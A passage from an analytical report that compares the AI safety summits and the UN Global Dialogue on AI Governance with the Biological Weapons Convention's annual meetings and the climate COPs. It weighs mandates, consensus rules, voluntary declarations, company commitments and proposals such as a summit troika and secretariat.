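The opening-day figure comes from a press appearance recorded in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the EU's figure comes from the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the lowest numbers, which the co-chairs published two months after the session. Most likely, the higher figures count people who registered and the lower ones count those who came. The United Nations' page for the 2027 session, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also gives 163 countries, so that is the safest number to use. All 193 member states were invited, but not all took part, contrary to what Guterres said in his opening speech.

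The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September. As UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, and closing them requires sustained investment and cooperation.
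- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

Hardly any government would dispute these points, and none of the points commits a particular government to do anything. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which are most of what an agreement would have to settle.

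### Why the Scientific Panel recommended nothing

The UN Scientific Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and they presented its first report in Geneva. They deliberately made no policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work of supplying evidence.

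The mandate was another reason not to recommend laws. Resolution 79/325 calls for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so any government unhappy with a list of recommended laws could have argued that the panel had exceeded its powers.

The panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also said that governments need evidence to regulate well, but that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on.

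The panel's co-chairs were more direct when speaking for themselves. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Bengio said that the world lacked the right national and international tools to govern AI. Ressa said the problem needed a multilateral solution through the UN and asked, "will its Member States move?" The panel's restraint leaves governments and the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to turn the evidence into proposals.

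### Was the AI Child Safety Pledge adopted?

Governments did not adopt the child-safety pledge that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in Geneva. Accounts such as *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*, by the campaign group 5Rights, cause confusion by describing him as "announcing" a new pledge. In the transcript of his speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said he was "calling for" one. It would set three rules for any AI system that a child can reach. Companies would have to test the system specifically for child safety, under independent oversight. They would have to stop it from generating sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove such images. The system would also have to connect a child in distress to human help.

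A Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence began in Geneva. UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) lists 17 countries that had signed on, including France, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain and India are not on the list.

The coalition has made more progress since July than the pledge has. In September it published an action plan for 2026–2027, Jeong Seung-pil (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. The plan includes common criteria for judging how AI affects children, access to models for outside researchers and, as a long-term aim, approval before release for AI services that claim to benefit children. In November OpenAI signed a related charter at the Paris Peace Forum and committed $2 million to the coalition's research network, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research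 on AI and children’s safety*. The charter contains shared principles and safeguards for the independence of the research. It is voluntary and separate from the pledge that Guterres proposed.

### How participants and observers judge the two forums

People have judged the summits largely by what they wanted from them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" because too little attention went to the pace and risks of AI. India's public broadcaster called the New Delhi declaration a significant milestone in global cooperation. That declaration has about three times as many endorsements as Bletchley Park's, but its signatories mostly took note of voluntary projects, while the Bletchley signatories named a danger and started work on it.

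Verdicts on the Global Dialogue are mixed but more favourable. Several participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion were optimistic, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape international AI governance. Others found the talk abstract and the way forward unclear, given the change of leadership at the UN and the rivalry between major powers. That rivalry has already led to separate initiatives. The same summer, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization proposed by China, and 34 joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

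Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, called the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other ways to cooperate are dwindling (Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The scholars at EJIL: Talk! think universal access to AI is the subject most likely to produce commitments. This seems plausible, since governments ranked capacity first, but focusing on access would leave the safety of the most advanced models to other forums.

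The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) credits the Dialogue's first session with testing the format and finding areas of broad agreement. It says the main difficulty is that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. The first co-chairs could avoid this problem by writing the summary themselves, but their successors, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, need governments to agree on common understandings around the session of 3–4 May 2027.

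Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, when he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Participants called for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. The summit's call to action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

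## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Several writers have drawn lessons for AI from the BWC, mostly about verification. None examines the yearly meetings in depth, and no published study seems to compare those meetings with the AI summits.

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare the BWC with four other arrangements, including nuclear inspections and the chemical weapons ban. They conclude that an AI agreement would need robust verification, because the BWC's reliance on self-reporting let the Soviet Union run a secret programme employing more than 50,000 people. They describe the yearly meetings briefly but draw no lesson from them. They also warn that consensus can cause gridlock, but their example is the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports rather than the BWC.

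Later work has a similar focus. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the BWC as a notoriously violated treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines the BWC clause that lets members leave on three months' notice, which none has done. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* takes the Soviet programme as a reason to keep talking to Beijing but sign nothing binding. According to his University of Oxford page, Haydn Belfield is doing doctoral research on what the control of nuclear, biological and cyber weapons can teach AI governance.

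In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) come closest to making the warning about the summits. They analysed 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They write that military AI could follow "the BWC path" of signed treaties, voluntary reporting and no verification. But they study weapons treaties, whereas the summits deal mainly with civilian AI and have no treaty.

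*Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* argues that the differences between the two dangers outweigh the similarities. This objection is weaker against a comparison of diplomatic meetings, since a veto works the same way whatever the subject.

### The warning and the reply

The warning is that a government under pressure to act on AI can instead send a minister, sign a declaration and point to the next summit. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called this a "pantomime of progress". The BWC's members adopted their first programme of meetings in 2002 to cover three years, and they were still renewing the arrangement in 2017.

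Work may also fail to accumulate from one meeting to the next. Sims observed in 2003 that each year's BWC meetings were formally separate. The AI summits are more exposed to this problem because each host chooses the agenda. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet report in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the Paris programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised safety frameworks at Seoul. But changing topics cannot fully explain the BWC's lack of progress, because from 2018 its experts returned to the same five subjects every year and governments still recorded no consensus in 2018 or 2019.

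Defenders of the summits reply that nothing better is available. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) calls a global AI treaty "a distant dream" and says an imperfect summit is better than none. It expects smaller expert or regional gatherings to produce solutions that large meetings later spread. Campos and Touzet point to the Geneva conference of 1955, where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power. They say it helped create a lasting forum for nuclear governance during the Cold War.

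Talk has led to negotiation within the BWC too, when the verification study that members commissioned in 1991 led to the Ad Hoc Group. Sims notes that once members had considered the experts' report, a majority of them could call the conference that created the group. In 2002, by contrast, the members left any further step to a Review Conference four years away. The reply is therefore more convincing where governments have agreed in advance how a discussion can lead to a decision, and the AI summits have no such arrangement.

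### Do weak mandates cause deadlock?

Littlewood thought each BWC programme went only as far as its members collectively wanted, which would make a weak mandate a result of disagreement. The events of 2001 and 2002 support him, since the United States rejected the protocol before it insisted on meetings with no mandate to negotiate.

The current Working Group provides a better test, because the 2022 Review Conference gave it a stronger mandate but kept the consensus rule. Its delegates have written a far more detailed text than the earlier meetings produced, which suggests that the mandate affects how much work diplomats do. But the consensus rule has let a few governments keep the text from being adopted. If the session that opened on 7 December 2026 adopts the report, that will suggest that weak mandates had been holding the members back. Another veto would support Littlewood's view. The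 Global Dialogue faces a similar test at its second session in May 2027.

Changing the voting rule has worked elsewhere, within limits. In 2007 a group of governments, frustrated by vetoes in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, began separate talks on cluster munitions called the Oslo Process. According to Wan and colleagues, these talks differed from the older forum because participants committed to a goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. The resulting treaty gained 111 signatories. The older forum has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

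Wan and colleagues recommend the Oslo method for autonomous weapons. But the United States, Russia and China did not sign the cluster munitions treaty it produced, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons. Voting let willing governments proceed, but it did not change the others' minds. This limit matters more for advanced AI, because the United States and China have most of the computing power.

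### Have the summits displaced a negotiation?

The BWC's meetings replaced a failed negotiation, but when the AI summits began in 2023, there were no negotiations on a worldwide treaty on advanced AI for them to replace.

The AI summits did not prevent countries from completing a treaty through a regional organisation, though the treaty may be weak. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2024) criticised its vague language about governments' duties and found its coverage of national security unclear.

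Summits could still keep a negotiation from starting by using up ministers' attention. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) urged governments to begin serious discussion of binding agreements at the next summit, and even to draft text for use once the risks became concrete. The declaration from that summit, held in New Delhi, contained only voluntary initiatives.

In November 2026, Guterres called for a multilateral framework within a year, and governments' responses could show why they will or won't negotiate one. If they decline because the summits and the Global Dialogue already cover the subject, the meetings will have displaced a negotiation, but it would be hard to blame the meetings if governments decline because they oppose binding rules.

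### Do voluntary declarations escape the veto?

No government can veto a summit declaration. Other countries signed the Paris declaration even though the United States and Britain refused. At a BWC meeting, a single refusal would have prevented an agreed text.

But a government can bargain over the wording if the host wants its signature. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a *Times* report that the United States had insisted the Paris statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The United States then refused to sign, and many observers suspected that wording on diversity and inclusivity was part of the reason. A year later, the United States and Britain endorsed the vaguer New Delhi declaration.

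Unlike the chair of a BWC meeting, a summit host can therefore choose between weakening the text to gain every signature and keeping a stronger text with fewer. Keeping the stronger text has value only if the remaining signatories act on it. The clearest evidence that they would is a specific commitment that a summit kept in the text over American or Chinese objections, with proof that the signatories carried it out.

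### What the legal ban changes

When the BWC's meetings stalled, its members still had a legal duty not to make biological weapons. That duty has no end date, and CEPA's *Negotiating AI limits and biological weapons* points out that the treaty already restricts the development of biological weapons that AI helps to design. Guterres told the Working Group on 7 December that the convention had helped to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, The Brussels Times reported. The AI summits are in a weaker position than the BWC's meetings were, because they will leave no comparable rule in force if they stall.

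The R Street Institute would dispute the value of such a rule. It argues that the ban held back the countries that complied while the Soviet Union secretly built a huge arsenal. The Soviet programme shows that an unverified ban cannot stop a country determined to cheat. The programme is weaker evidence that the ban harmed the countries that complied, because the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed.

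A ban also gives governments a standard they can hold one another to. The United States accused Russia and North Korea of violating the BWC in its 2025 compliance report, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, and Russia has made its own accusations against the United States. A government can hardly violate a declaration in which it only took note of a voluntary charter. If governments began to formally accuse one another of breaking summit commitments, and the accused felt obliged to answer, the declarations would be starting to work like rules.

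### Companies as participants

Companies attended some BWC meetings, but the treaty's duties fall on governments. In AI, a few companies build the most advanced systems. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which governments own. The speaker adds that AI, unlike biological weapons, is not yet universally regarded as dangerous.

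Companies can make their own commitments at the AI summits, which gives the summits a way around disagreements between governments that the BWC's meetings lacked. China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, but the Chinese company Zhipu signed the company commitments made at the same summit, as did two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* suggests that Beijing allowed Zhipu to join as a trial balloon.

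Brookings found the commitments companies made in Seoul less specific than those the White House had obtained earlier, which covered adversarial testing and the watermarking of AI-generated content. The Seoul text did add thresholds for intolerable risk. These will be tested when a company has a profitable model that exceeds its threshold and a competitor is about to release a similar one. If the company holds its model back and cites its Seoul commitment, the summits will have achieved something that was never attempted at the BWC's meetings.

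### The speed of AI

At the pace the UN Scientific Panel estimated, the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle grows between threefold and eightfold a year. Over five years, the interval between BWC Review Conferences, it would grow at least 380-fold. The trend may not last that long, but even the slower rate would leave a review held every five years badly out of date.

Holding AI summits roughly every year reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The BWC's members also met every year, but the delay arose because they had to wait for a Review Conference before they could act. The more hopeful BWC precedent was also slow, with ten years passing between the decision to study verification and the chairman's draft protocol. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Belfield's acknowledgement that AI institutions modelled on the nuclear ones might take "years or decades"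 to build.

Speed could also help, if a sudden danger changed what governments wanted. Chatham House thinks a crisis may come before effective institutions exist, and advises supporters of AI governance to prepare strategies for it. The next serious international incident will show whether governments agree on a joint response within weeks or refer the matter to the next summit.

### Proposals to redesign the summits

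In 2003 Sims wanted the chairs of the first three BWC rounds to coordinate as a "troika", so that each year's work could build on the last. He called this "a faint prospect". The United States was likely to distrust any link between the years, and some non-aligned states also seemed opposed. Tóth, who had drafted the programme, warned that it could become an "empty shell or fig leaf" if governments did not prepare seriously.

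*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) praises the first two summits but warns that letting each host lead the agenda can fragment work on long-term problems. It proposes a troika of the previous, current and next hosts. The memo's 30 authors, including Bengio and Belfield, do not all endorse every recommendation. The BWC eventually adopted some of the remedies the memo recommends.

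| Remedy | What happened in the BWC | Proposal for the AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between chairs | Sims suggested a troika but thought it unlikely | Past, current and next hosts work together, with hosts chosen two years ahead |
| Secretariat | A small permanent unit from 2006 | A small core team stays between summits and works with the host's staff |
| Continuing agenda | Standing topics from 2012 | A committee of leading AI countries keeps a multi-year plan |
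| Work between main meetings | Experts met before governments each year | Technical and ministerial meetings track earlier commitments |

Velasco and colleagues also propose dividing each summit into two tracks. The first would deal with the governance of advanced AI. They suggest 16 possible members for it, including the United States, China, India and the EU, with leading companies as observers. In the second, a wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public.

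The BWC's experience suggests that a secretariat and a stable agenda help members remember earlier work but do not make them agree. These remedies may still work better for the AI summits, because some of the summits' failures seem to come from a lack of continuity. A permanent team could have put the Seoul companies' frameworks on the Paris agenda, though it could not have made governments agree on common thresholds of severe risk. The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, could show how much continuity matters if the hosts review earlier promises one by one and publish the results. If governments and companies then kept more of their promises, poor follow-up would have been a large part of the problem.

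Political support for this structure is uncertain. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that too much structure could weaken the commitment of hosts, who value the freedom to shape their own summit. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* warns that a central institution could become slow and brittle. The United States may also be reluctant, as it was in 2003. Chatham House notes that the US did not back the International AI Safety Report, one of the few projects that has continued from one summit to the next.

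### The climate conferences as a rival comparison

France presented the Paris summit as AI's equivalent of the UN climate conferences, known as COPs. Like the BWC's meetings, COPs are held every year under a treaty, but COPs can also take decisions. The first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, prepared the way for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on industrialised countries' emissions.

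Perlo uses this history mainly as a warning. The United States never ratified Kyoto, partly because the protocol exempted China as a developing country, and many other countries missed their targets. Governments needed 21 COPs to reach the Paris Agreement, whose central provisions on reducing emissions are not binding. The COPs could take decisions and so produced a treaty quickly, but this power did not secure the participation of the United States, the country whose absence mattered most.

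The climate negotiations still have a better record than the BWC's yearly meetings. When Kyoto failed, negotiators could try a different kind of agreement. The BWC's members had no forum with a mandate to do the same until 2022.

Perlo recognises that the comparison is imperfect. AI involves sharper national security rivalries than climate change did, and a few countries control the most advanced computing. An AI agreement might therefore need fewer participants, but the two most important ones are direct rivals. The COPs also grew out of an existing treaty with its own secretariat. Velasco and colleagues describe the AI summits as taking the "reverse" path, with meetings first and institutions perhaps later. The AI summits will resemble the early COPs more than the BWC's meetings if a summit agrees to open negotiations and sets a deadline for them.
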